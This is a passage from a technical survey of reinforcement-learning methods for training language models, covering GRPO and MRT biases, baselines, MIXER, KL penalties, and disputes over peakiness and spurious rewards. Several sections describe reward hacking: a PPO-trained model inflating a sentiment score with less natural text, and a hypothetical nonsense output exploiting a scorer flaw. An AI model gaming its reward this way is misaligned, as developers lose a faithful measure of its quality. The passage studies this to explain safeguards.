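With pass/fail rewards, the distortion is easy to calculate. If the generator solves a question with probability q, the standard deviation of the reward is √(q(1 − q)). For large groups, the gradient from that question becomes ∇q / √(q(1 − q)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √q. Training therefore raises the average of this function instead of the average success rate. A question the generator solves 99% or 1% of the time gets about five times the weight of one it solves half the time. For example, raising the success rate on one question from 94% to 98% increases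 the average of this function about twice as much as raising it on another from 50% to 55%, even though the change from 50% to 55% adds more correct answers.

Liu and colleagues identified this bias in 2025 and removed the division in a corrected version, Dr. GRPO. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the division has not improved results in later work and that developers can omit it. The harm may be small, however, since GRPO with the division beat RLOO on two of the four tests in Huang and colleagues' comparison and lost on the other two.

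A group whose outputs all earn the same reward gives either method no learning signal, because every advantage is zero. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) reports a GRPO run on mathematics in which such groups held about 60% of the samples at the start and over 80% later. One remedy is to keep sampling until a group contains both a success and a failure. Xu and Ding calculate that this takes 1/(q(1 − q)) − 1 samples on average, where q is the generator's success rate on the question, or about ten samples when q is 10%.

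### Minimum risk training

Researchers in machine translation often used another many-sample method, minimum risk training (MRT). Och proposed it in 2003, and Shen and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in 2016. The generator samples k outputs, and the trainer rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1 within the sample:

Q(yᵢ) = p(yᵢ)^α / Σⱼ p(yⱼ)^α

Training then raises the average reward under Q. The exponent α controls how much the original probabilities count: near zero, all the sampled outputs get almost equal weight. Since this average is an ordinary formula in the probabilities, backpropagation can differentiate it. The gradient is

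α Σᵢ Q(yᵢ) · (r(yᵢ) − r̄) · ∇log p(yᵢ)

where r̄ is the average reward under Q. MRT thus has a baseline built in. But r̄ includes each output's own reward, and so do the weights Q, and here the effect is more than a constant factor.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, prove this with a small counterexample. A generator has one parameter θ between 0 and 0.5, and three possible outputs:

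| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | θ | 1 |
| b | 2θ² | 0 |
| c | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ², which peaks at θ = 0.25. With samples of two and α = 1, the average MRT gradient is positive below about θ = 0.295 and negative above it, so training with small steps settles near 0.295. The most informative common sample contains a and c. Raising θ appears to help in that sample because a becomes more likely relative to c, while the sample omits the worthless output b, which also becomes more likely. REINFORCE avoids this error because it uses each output's actual probability, which accounts for the outputs missing from the sample.

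The loss in expected reward is small in this example, from 0.5625 at the peak to 0.5605 at the MRT solution. Choshen and colleagues note that a different choice of parameter could put the two solutions arbitrarily far apart, although the loss in reward would stay the same. Still, the proof shows that MRT lacks REINFORCE's guarantee of following the gradient of the expected reward. On the other hand, MRT does not lower the probability of outputs merely because they were not sampled, which may speed up learning.

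### Credit for individual tokens

All the baselines described so far can leave every token in an output with the same advantage. In the earlier example of directions to the station, "right" and the misspelt "passed" both get credit for the traveller's arrival. A baseline that depends on the text generated before each token can give the two words different advantages.

A critic does this by predicting the reward before and after each token. Suppose it predicts a success rate of 0.5 after "turn" and 0.9 after "turn right". The token "right" then gets an advantage of 0.4. If the prediction is 0.9 both before and after "passed", that token gets an advantage of zero. Methods that use a critic this way are called actor-critic methods, and the generator is the actor. The critic greatly reduces the noise, but errors in its predictions lead to errors in the advantages. PPO usually blends these one-step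 differences with comparisons over longer stretches that rely more on the actual reward. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the blend, and so the balance between noise and the critic's errors.

Rollouts replace the critic's prediction with the average score of several completions, which the generator produces from a given token onward. Choshen and colleagues used this method to compute token rewards for translation with BLEU. It avoids the critic's errors, but five completions at each position of a 20-token sentence require generating 100 extra texts.

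Rennie and colleagues tried a version that needs less computation and uses one greedy completion for each word. The baseline for a word is the score of a caption that keeps the sampled words before it and finishes greedily. Subtracting this baseline from the sampled caption's score shows whether the sampled words from that point on improved on the greedy ones. A second version also cut the sampled text short after a few words and finished it greedily. Neither gave a significant further gain on captions, which are short enough that a single score may be adequate. *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a family of such estimates that compare outputs over stretches of n words.

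Some metrics can score an unfinished text, so each token can have its own reward. If a partial translation scores 0.30 and the next word raises the score to 0.36, that word's reward is 0.06. Each token is then credited with its own gain and all later gains. These add up to the final score minus the partial score just before the token, so this is the same as using that partial score as a baseline. The token-level version of the proof shows that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The method does not help with a test that only a complete program can pass.

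Finer credit probably matters more in longer tasks. De Oliveira and colleagues compared PPO with several methods without a critic on five standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated humanoid walk. PPO did clearly better on every task except the pole, which has short episodes. This is weak evidence about text because the groups in their GRPO runs mixed episodes from different starting positions, whereas a language model's group shares one prompt. PPO also discounted distant rewards in the main comparison, and the other methods did not.

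### Better baselines from 2025 and 2026

Sampling from large language models takes a lot of compute, so trainers often draw only two to eight outputs per question, and large industrial runs rarely draw more than 32. With so few outputs, the group mean is noisy. Three recent methods improve the estimate by using information from outside the group or by weighting the outputs differently.

Zeng and colleagues borrow from the other questions in the batch. Their shrinkage baseline is

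b = (1 − λ) × (mean reward of the other outputs for this question) + λ × (mean reward for the other questions)

The weight λ on the other questions' mean is close to v/(v + s), where v is the noise in the mean of this question's other outputs and s is the spread of the true means between questions. λ is large when each question has few outputs or the questions are similarly hard. Suppose λ is 0.5, the other questions average 0.4, and the three other outputs for this question all fail. RLOO's baseline is 0, while the shrinkage baseline is 0.2. If the fourth output fails too, its advantage is −0.2 instead of 0, so a group of failures still produces an update. The expected gradient stays correct because both means leave out the output's own reward and the program estimates λ from other questions.

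The method adds almost no computation. In four training runs, it lowered the gradient variance by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% compared with RLOO. Accuracy rose by a relative 2.3% to 5.5% on mathematics and 4.8% to 15.2% on logic puzzles. The gains were smaller in the broadest comparison, where Zeng and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with six baselines and averaged five runs of each. With two, four and eight outputs per question, the shrinkage baseline scored 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9%, while the best other baseline in each case scored 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3%.

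Xu and Ding draw one output per question instead of a group. Their baseline is a running estimate of the generator's success rate on that question, which the program stores between visits. The program counts successes and failures and shrinks both counts before adding a new result, so that old results fade. With counts of 2 and 6, the estimate is 0.25. If the program shrinks the counts by a tenth and then records a success, they become 2.8 and 5.4, and the estimate rises to 0.34. The more the generator has changed since the last visit, the faster the old counts fade. The program uses the estimate from before the new result, so the baseline does not depend on the output being scored. To start the estimates, Xu and Ding drew eight outputs for every question before training.

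Xu and Ding trained an eight-billion-parameter model that could run Python code, and tested it on five sets of competition mathematics problems. When the model answered each problem 32 times and took the most common answer, it scored 63.8% on average, against 60.4% for GRPO. The average accuracy of the individual answers was nearly the same, 56.0% against 55.7%. The baseline may not explain even the larger difference, because their method also normalises advantages over the whole batch and samples questions of medium difficulty more often. The extra sampling gives those questions more weight, while GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives them less.

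The method also saves time, since no output has to wait for the rest of its group. In Xu and Ding's simulation of long tasks with tools, collecting 24 outputs took 112 seconds instead of 486. Both procedures started 48 outputs, but this method kept the first 24 to finish, while the other kept the first whole groups to finish. Keeping only the fastest outputs can bias training, because without the slow ones the sample no longer represents what the generator writes.

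Huang and colleagues estimate the best constant derived above from the other outputs in the group, weighting each reward by the squared length of that output's gradient. They include the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from an earlier one, in the reward. If all the gradients have the same length, the result is RLOO's baseline. With a fixed learning rate, their method had the highest accuracy on all four tests, ahead of PPO, RLOO, GRPO and ReMax (a version of the greedy baseline for language models). It beat the next-best method by 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points, but the largest margin was a single problem on a 40-problem test.

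They also measured the noise relative to the signal, as the variance of the gradient divided by its squared length. This ratio was about 13,400 for their baseline, 14,300 for GRPO, 16,700 for RLOO and 17,400 for PPO. The same ratio is 2.3 in the three-output example with the mean baseline. Their baseline had about a fifth less relative noise than RLOO, but it requires computing the length of each output's gradient separately, which the simpler baselines do not.

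## How does training start, and what keeps the generator close to ordinary language?

REINFORCE makes a generator more likely to repeat outputs that scored well, so the generator must already produce some. A generator with random parameters almost never does. Developers therefore start from a generator that has learned from human text, and they often add a training term that keeps it close to that text.

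### Why a random start fails

Suppose an untrained generator writes 15-word outputs, choosing each word with equal probability from a vocabulary of 10,000. It can write 10⁶⁰ different texts. ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's pairs of neighbouring words also appear in the output. A 15-word output and a 15-word reference each have 14 such pairs, so the chance of even one match is about 14 × 14 / 10⁸, or one in 500,000. BLEU in its usual form is zero unless a run of four words matches, which happens about once in 70 trillion outputs.

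An output with a reward of zero produces no update. A baseline does not help when every reward is zero, because their average is zero too. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues tried plain REINFORCE from a random start and could not get it to converge in a reasonable time.

### MIXER: cross-entropy first, then longer and longer endings

Their solution was MIXER, short for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce. It works in three steps:

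1. Train the generator with cross-entropy alone for 20 passes through the data (25 for translation).
2. For the next five passes, keep cross-entropy for all but the last two words of each text (three for translation). The generator writes those last words itself, and REINFORCE trains them on the score.
3. Every five passes, move another two or three words from cross-entropy to REINFORCE, until REINFORCE trains the whole text.

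The first step narrows the search. Ranzato and colleagues measured this with perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each position. It was about 50 for a trained language model and close to 10,000 for a random one. Fifty options at each of 15 positions still allow about 3 × 10²⁵ texts, but most of them are plausible. In the second step, the generator receives the beginning of a reference text and has to find only two or three good words to continue it.

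Ranzato and colleagues tested MIXER on writing headlines for news articles, translating German subtitles of TED talks into English, and captioning images. They used small recurrent networks, which were standard at the time. The table compares MIXER with cross-entropy, scheduled sampling (which mixes the generator's own words into the text it continues during training but uses no reward), and their simple continuous relaxation. In every case, the generator chose its most probable word at each step.

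| Task | Metric | Cross-entropy | Scheduled sampling | Relaxation | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

MIXER had the best score on all three tasks, but the reward may not explain all of the gain. In translation, scheduled sampling raised the score by 2.4 points without any reward, compared with 3.0 for MIXER, so much of the improvement may come from training on the generator's own partial outputs. For headlines, scheduled sampling lowered the score, so the reward probably mattered more.

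Each main model did best on the metric it was trained on. Training on ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU below its score under cross-entropy training, but training on BLEU raised ROUGE-2 to 15.1. One likely reason is that ROUGE-2 measured only how much of the reference the output recovered, so it did not penalize extra words, while BLEU penalizes unmatched ones.

Later work found that the gradual schedule was not always necessary. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) finished training a summariser with cross-entropy, then switched directly to training it on the ROUGE scores of whole summaries.

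### What a pretrained model does and does not solve

Today the start is usually a large pretrained language model. It already writes fluent text, but it may still earn nearly the same reward for everything it writes on a given input. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that this is enough to stall training, even when the reward is far from its maximum. For a single input,

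length of the gradient ≤ 6 · L · J · σ^(2/3)

where L is the output length in tokens, J measures how strongly the logits respond to small changes in the parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the generator's outputs. As σ approaches zero, so does the gradient.

Suppose a generator picks its answer through a single softmax. The correct answer has probability q and gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0. The exact gradient of the expected reward with respect to the correct answer's logit is q(1 − q), while cross-entropy training on that answer raises the logit in proportion to 1 − q. When q is 0.5, these are 0.25 and 0.5. When q is 0.0001, they are about 0.0001 and 0.9999. The reward gradient is therefore close to zero when the correct answer is very unlikely, which is when the cross-entropy gradient is largest.

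Better sampling would not fix this. Razin and colleagues also ran experiments with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient. Training on the reward still made very slow progress on inputs with a small σ, while training with cross-entropy quickly reached the maximum reward on them.

They then used PPO to train T5 to answer questions about stories. Before this training, the model often continued the story instead of answering the question. PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.101, compared with 0.537 when it followed a cross-entropy phase. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output all did worse than ordinary PPO. After a shorter cross-entropy phase, with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the training steps, PPO still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after the full phase.

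A newer experiment fits this pattern. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small pretrained models on school mathematics, using either cross-entropy on worked solutions or a variant of GRPO that rewarded correct final answers.

| Model | Before training | Cross-entropy | GRPO variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | about 61% | 63% | 79% |
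| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | about 8% | 32% | 23% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | about 3% | 24% | 12% |

Training with the reward was more effective than training on worked solutions only for the model that could already solve many of the problems. With only three models, which also differ in other ways, this comparison cannot prove that starting accuracy made the difference.

### Choosing inputs on which the rewards differ

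Methods that compare several outputs for the same input learn nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. With a pass/fail reward, a generator that solves a question with probability q gets all G outputs right with probability q^G and all of them wrong with probability (1 − q)^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G

*ThinkPrior* (2026) uses this probability to decide which questions to train on. With eight outputs per question, it is 99.2% when q is 50%, 33.7% when q is 5% or 95%, and 7.7% when q is 1%.

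Many questions in common training sets are too hard for the models trained on them. *SPEED-RL* (2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got no correct answers on 34% of the problems, and one with 7 billion got none on 25.8%.

The simplest remedy is to test the inputs in advance. *Act Wisely* (2026) sampled eight outputs for each input and kept only the inputs with both successes and failures. But this selection goes out of date as the generator improves. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) selected problems by their past success rates and checked the selection again during training. Most of the problems the second check removed were fairly easy, which suggests that the older success rates had become unreliable.

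Another approach predicts the model's current success rate on each prompt and chooses prompts close to a target rate. In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025), a target of 50% worked better than 30% or 70% on number puzzles. The 70% target filled the batches with puzzles that the model always solved, and the 30% target filled them with puzzles that it never solved.

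Selecting problems makes training more efficient, but it does not help the generator learn to solve the ones left out. A problem that the generator has not yet solved contributes nothing to training until practice on other problems, or cross-entropy training on worked solutions, leads to a first success. Graded rewards such as BLEU restrict the choice of problems less because different outputs rarely get the same score. BLEUBERI, a 2025 method that trains on BLEU, deliberately selects hard examples.

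### Keeping some cross-entropy in the loss

A good start does not guarantee that the generator stays fluent. A reward usually measures only part of what makes a text good, and training can raise that part at the expense of the rest. One way to limit the damage is to keep training on reference texts at the same time, with the loss

γ · L_RL + (1 − γ) · L_XE

where L_RL is the REINFORCE loss, L_XE is the cross-entropy loss, and γ sets the balance. Paulus and colleagues used this loss because a metric such as ROUGE can rise without the text becoming more readable, whereas cross-entropy trains the generator to write like the references. Their readers found the resulting summaries more readable than those from ROUGE training alone.

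Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.9984, which leaves cross-entropy a weight of 0.0016. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) used 0.9985 for a ROUGE reward, 0.9995 for a version of ROUGE that gives important words more weight, and 0.9999 for a reward based on whether the summary follows logically from the reference.

These values look extreme because the two losses differ in size. Both papers used the greedy output's score as the baseline, so the REINFORCE loss multiplies each log-probability by the difference between the sampled output's score and the greedy one's. If a sampled summary scores 0.05 higher than the greedy one, the loss multiplies the log-probability of each of its tokens by about 0.05, while cross-entropy with equal weight would multiply that of each reference token by 1.

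With γ at 0.9984, the cross-entropy push shrinks to 0.0016, about a thirtieth of the push from the reward in this example. It probably still matters because the reward pushes change direction from one sample to the next and largely cancel, while the cross-entropy pushes always point towards the references. The right value of γ depends on the scale of the reward, so developers must retune it whenever they change the reward. The method also needs reference texts, which many tasks with a task-based reward lack.

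### Charging for distance from an earlier model

The other common anchor needs no references. It keeps a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one that training started from, and lowers the reward when the generator moves away from it. If p(y) is the generator's probability for a text and p₀(y) is the earlier model's, the reward becomes

r(y) − β · log(p(y) / p₀(y))

β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has raised a text's probability from 0.01 to 0.04 and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14. If a text has become less likely, the penalty is negative and adds to the reward. The average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the generator's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give every text the same probability.

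The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so programs can apply the penalty to each token separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the score is usually given at the end of the text, while the penalty is spread over the tokens.

The new reward contains p(y), so it depends on the generator's parameters. This adds a term to the REINFORCE gradient, −β · E[∇log p(y)], but the term is zero because probabilities add up to 1. A program can therefore treat the penalty as a constant when it computes the gradient, as it does the score.

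The penalty changes which generator is best. Without it, a generator that always writes the top-scoring text earns the highest expected reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

To find the best generator with the penalty, write the objective as a sum over all texts:

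Σ p(y) [r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y))] = −β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / (p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

The quantity p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) does not add up to 1 over all texts, so divide it by its total, Z. This gives a new distribution:

p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting Z · p*(y) into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(p, p*)

where KL(p, p*) is the divergence of the generator from p*. Since Z does not depend on the generator, the objective is highest when that divergence is zero, which means that p equals p*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof line by line. Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayesian updating, in which the earlier model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence.

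The earlier example with three texts shows the effect of β. The rewards of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Generator | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
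| Optimum, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

A fourth text, D, is a string of nonsense that exploits a flaw in the scorer and earns 1.0. The earlier model gives it a probability of one in a trillion. Without the penalty, the best generator writes only D. With β at 0.1, D's extra reward over C multiplies its odds relative to C by only 2.7, so D remains extremely rare. D becomes more likely than C only when β falls below about 0.004. The penalty therefore guards against scorer flaws that only strange text can exploit, but it does little against flaws in text that is already likely under the earlier model.

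This protection reduces the expected reward, which falls in the table with every increase in β. In a related result for models that reason in text before answering, Sullivan and Koller prove that any fixed limit on the models' distance from human language lowers the highest reward they can reach. The size of the reduction depends on the task, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the result experimentally.

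The penalty can also affect training when the reward provides no signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems for which 512 attempts had all earned the same reward. The advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the updates, so training on these problems mainly kept the model close to its earlier version.

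### Training with and without the penalty

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) introduced RL4LMs, a library for training language models on arbitrary rewards, and used it to test the penalty. They trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. They measured naturalness by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a language model to predict.

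| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Cross-entropy on positive reviews | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.605 | 33.5 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.859 | 37.6 |

The reward rose easily without the penalty, but the text became less natural, and Ramamurthy and colleagues concluded that the model was reward hacking. Naturalness also depended on how they assigned credit to tokens. Their standard setup gave early tokens less credit for the final score. When they gave every token full credit, perplexity rose to 41.0 even with the penalty.

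The penalty also depends on a good earlier model. The pretrained model did poorly at writing a sentence containing a given set of words and at describing part of a table. When the penalty kept the generator close to that model, the generator learned to repeat parts of its input. Using a model first trained on the task with cross-entropy reduced the problem.

Even with a flawed reward, the penalty may do little more than stopping training early would. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which, at the same distance from the starting model, the penalty led to a higher training reward but did not improve the quality that the reward was supposed to measure.

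More recent work often drops the penalty when a program can check the answer. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on human preferences is reliable only for text like its training text, so the generator has to stay near that text. A program that checks a final answer does not have this weakness. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the frozen copy needs.

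Most of the results on reasoning tasks support this, though the differences are often small:

- In *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty raised average accuracy by 2.4 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 1.9 points for one with 7 billion.
- *iGRPO* (2026) compared several small values of β with zero and found only marginal gains from the penalty, too small to justify the extra machinery.
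- In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it raised GRPO's average accuracy from 53.4% to 54.0%, but lowered it from 54.1% to 53.3% with the reward that the paper proposes.
- In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a fairly strong penalty (β = 0.04) delayed the collapse of a long GRPO run but substantially lowered accuracy.

These comparisons measure accuracy, which can rise even while language drift makes the reasoning harder to read.

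The penalty still helps when the reward is easy to exploit or training is going wrong for another reason. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewards a model for being certain of its output, even when that output is wrong. A small penalty moderately reduced the resulting collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Where to Look* (2026) trained models to move through a scene to a given viewpoint. The success rate was 24.8% after supervised training. GRPO lowered it to 15.0% with a penalty weight β of 0.05 and to 9.4% with β at 0.01, so the stronger penalty reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

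## Does the reward cause the gains, or does training only sharpen the model?

A generator can score higher after reward training without having learned anything from the reward. REINFORCE trains on the generator's own samples, which are mostly texts to which it already assigns high probability, so likely tokens may become even more likely regardless of their reward. That alone can raise a score such as BLEU. Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect and suspected that it explained part of the reported gains in machine translation. The same dispute has since arisen over large language models trained to do mathematics.

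### How likely tokens gain whatever they earn

Suppose a captioning program gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, every output earns a reward of 1, and there is no baseline. Drawing "cat" raises the logit of "cat" by 0.1 times the learning rate, and drawing "dog" lowers it by 0.9 times the learning rate. The average change is zero, but nine updates in ten raise the logit. A translation system rarely samples more than a few times from the same partial sentence, so in most contexts it never draws the less likely word, which would offset those increases.

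Choshen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 next-token distributions from a pretrained translation model. A single update with a constant reward lowered their average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens, so the drop means the distributions became more peaked.

A second simulation started from similar distributions over a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. One token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens earned 1, and all others earned 0. The best token became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second most probable. If it had started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. The learning rate was 0.1, about a thousand times the usual rate in translation. However, each simulated distribution had its own parameters, whereas contexts in a real network share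 parameters, so a word that earns a high reward in one sentence can become more likely in others.

They then used REINFORCE to train a German–English translation system on a reward based on BLEU. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73, but it rose almost as much, to 30.72, when they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1. Training with the BLEU reward mostly moved reference tokens from second place to first. When the pretrained system did not rank the reference token first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time. The simulation suggests that REINFORCE can barely move tokens ranked that low.

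### What happens when there is more to learn

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the reward matters when the generator still has something to learn from it. They trained systems to translate German TED talks into English, with BLEU as the reward. They started with one system already trained on TED talks (the IWSLT14 dataset) and another trained on WMT15, a much larger collection of other text. The second system had to adapt to the talks. The table gives BLEU on TED talks, averaged over three runs for each kind of reward training. The systems used beam search, keeping five partial translations at each step.

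| Training on TED talks | Pretrained on TED talks | Pretrained on WMT15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward of 1 | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same, rewards rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| The same, minus a running average of past rewards | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| MRT with five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

No method improved the system already trained on the domain by more than 0.56 points. For the other system, training with the BLEU reward added between 2.3 and 6.7 points, while training with a constant reward added nothing. Training that system on its own translations of the new sentences did not help either, so exposure to new German text cannot explain the gains. MRT did best even though its gradient is biased, but it used five scored translations per sentence where REINFORCE used one. Cross-entropy training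 on the reference translations reached 29.38, so training on a score alone achieved much of the improvement available from the references.

The WMT15 system also shows that a model can become more peaked without improving. With the constant reward, the average probability of the model's top token rose by 0.52, compared with 0.40 for the plain BLEU reward. But the probability of the reference token fell by 0.12, whereas it rose by 0.10 with the BLEU reward. The constant-reward BLEU score equals the starting score in all three runs, probably because the model from before training was selected using held-out data. The constant reward may therefore have made the model worse without lowering the reported BLEU score.

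Both sets of results can be true. Choshen and colleagues drew their training sentences from data the system had already learned from, so a good reward could improve it only slightly. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's gains were just as small in the domain their system had already been trained on.

Positive rewards also make an informative signal act much like a constant one. If a system's translations score between 0.25 and 0.35, each update without a baseline is 0.30 times the constant-reward update, plus or minus at most 0.05 times that update. Only the variation of up to 0.05 distinguishes good translations from bad ones. Subtracting the average reward removes the constant part, and doing so raised the WMT15 system's score by 1.9 points.

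The conflict remains unresolved. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also used a constant reward of 1, with no baseline, and saw no gain even in the familiar domain. Choshen and colleagues had tuned their baseline and found that learning stopped altogether when they subtracted enough to bring the expected reward to zero. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's later study, subtracting the average reward helped. The two studies used different models, data and learning rates, and neither shows which difference explains the conflicting results.

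### Random rewards that improve mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case in large language models. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model already trained on a great deal of mathematics. Before GRPO, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
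|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer among 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

For Qwen, random rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, gained little from random rewards or got worse. On problems from a 2025 competition, written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage even for Qwen, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

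Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code in its solutions, although it had no way to run the code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions. It solved 60.9% of the problems on which it did so and 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 90%. Shao and colleagues also raised the model's accuracy without training, from 49.4% to 64.4%, by making it begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%.

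Why random rewards should favour any habit is less clear, because GRPO compares each output with its group, so random advantages average to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. With ε at 0.2, a token whose probability starts at 0.02 gets no further encouragement once it reaches 0.024. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its increase. Random rewards can therefore strengthen likely tokens more than unlikely ones. When the researchers disabled clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though performance in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

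Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful. Clipping lowers entropy, but they find that lower entropy alone does not guarantee better answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model. They attribute these gains to strong models writing few wrong answers, which leaves a random reward fewer mistakes to reinforce.

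Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance.

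Memorised test problems cannot be the whole story either. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated word problems and saved copies of OLMo-2 from different points in its original training:

- A copy from the end of general pretraining solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3.
- A slightly later copy had begun to learn from selected, task-focused text and solved 13.5%. Random rewards added an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

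The average change with random rewards varied widely across twelve copies from the later stage, from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points for only three.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained both copies on the same stored outputs with the same random rewards. When the outputs came from the later copy, that copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Both copies were trained on the same number of mistakes rewarded by chance, so Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for the difference. Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%. A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so these gains must come from what the model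 had already learned and from cues in the prompt.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that earlier training also affects how well a model copes with partly wrong rewards. They used GRPO and corrupted some of the answers that determined the reward. Once half or more of the answers were wrong, a Llama model learning mathematics did worse on new problems, and so did a Qwen model learning graph puzzles, a subject rare in pretraining data. The Llama model's training reward rose about equally at every level of corruption, which suggests that it was memorising the answers. After more pretraining on mathematics and supervised training on worked reasoning, another Llama model could learn from partly wrong rewards.

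### New abilities, or old ones made likelier

Even when correct rewards clearly beat random ones, training may only make the model more reliable at producing what it could already produce occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems the model solves in at least one of k attempts.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

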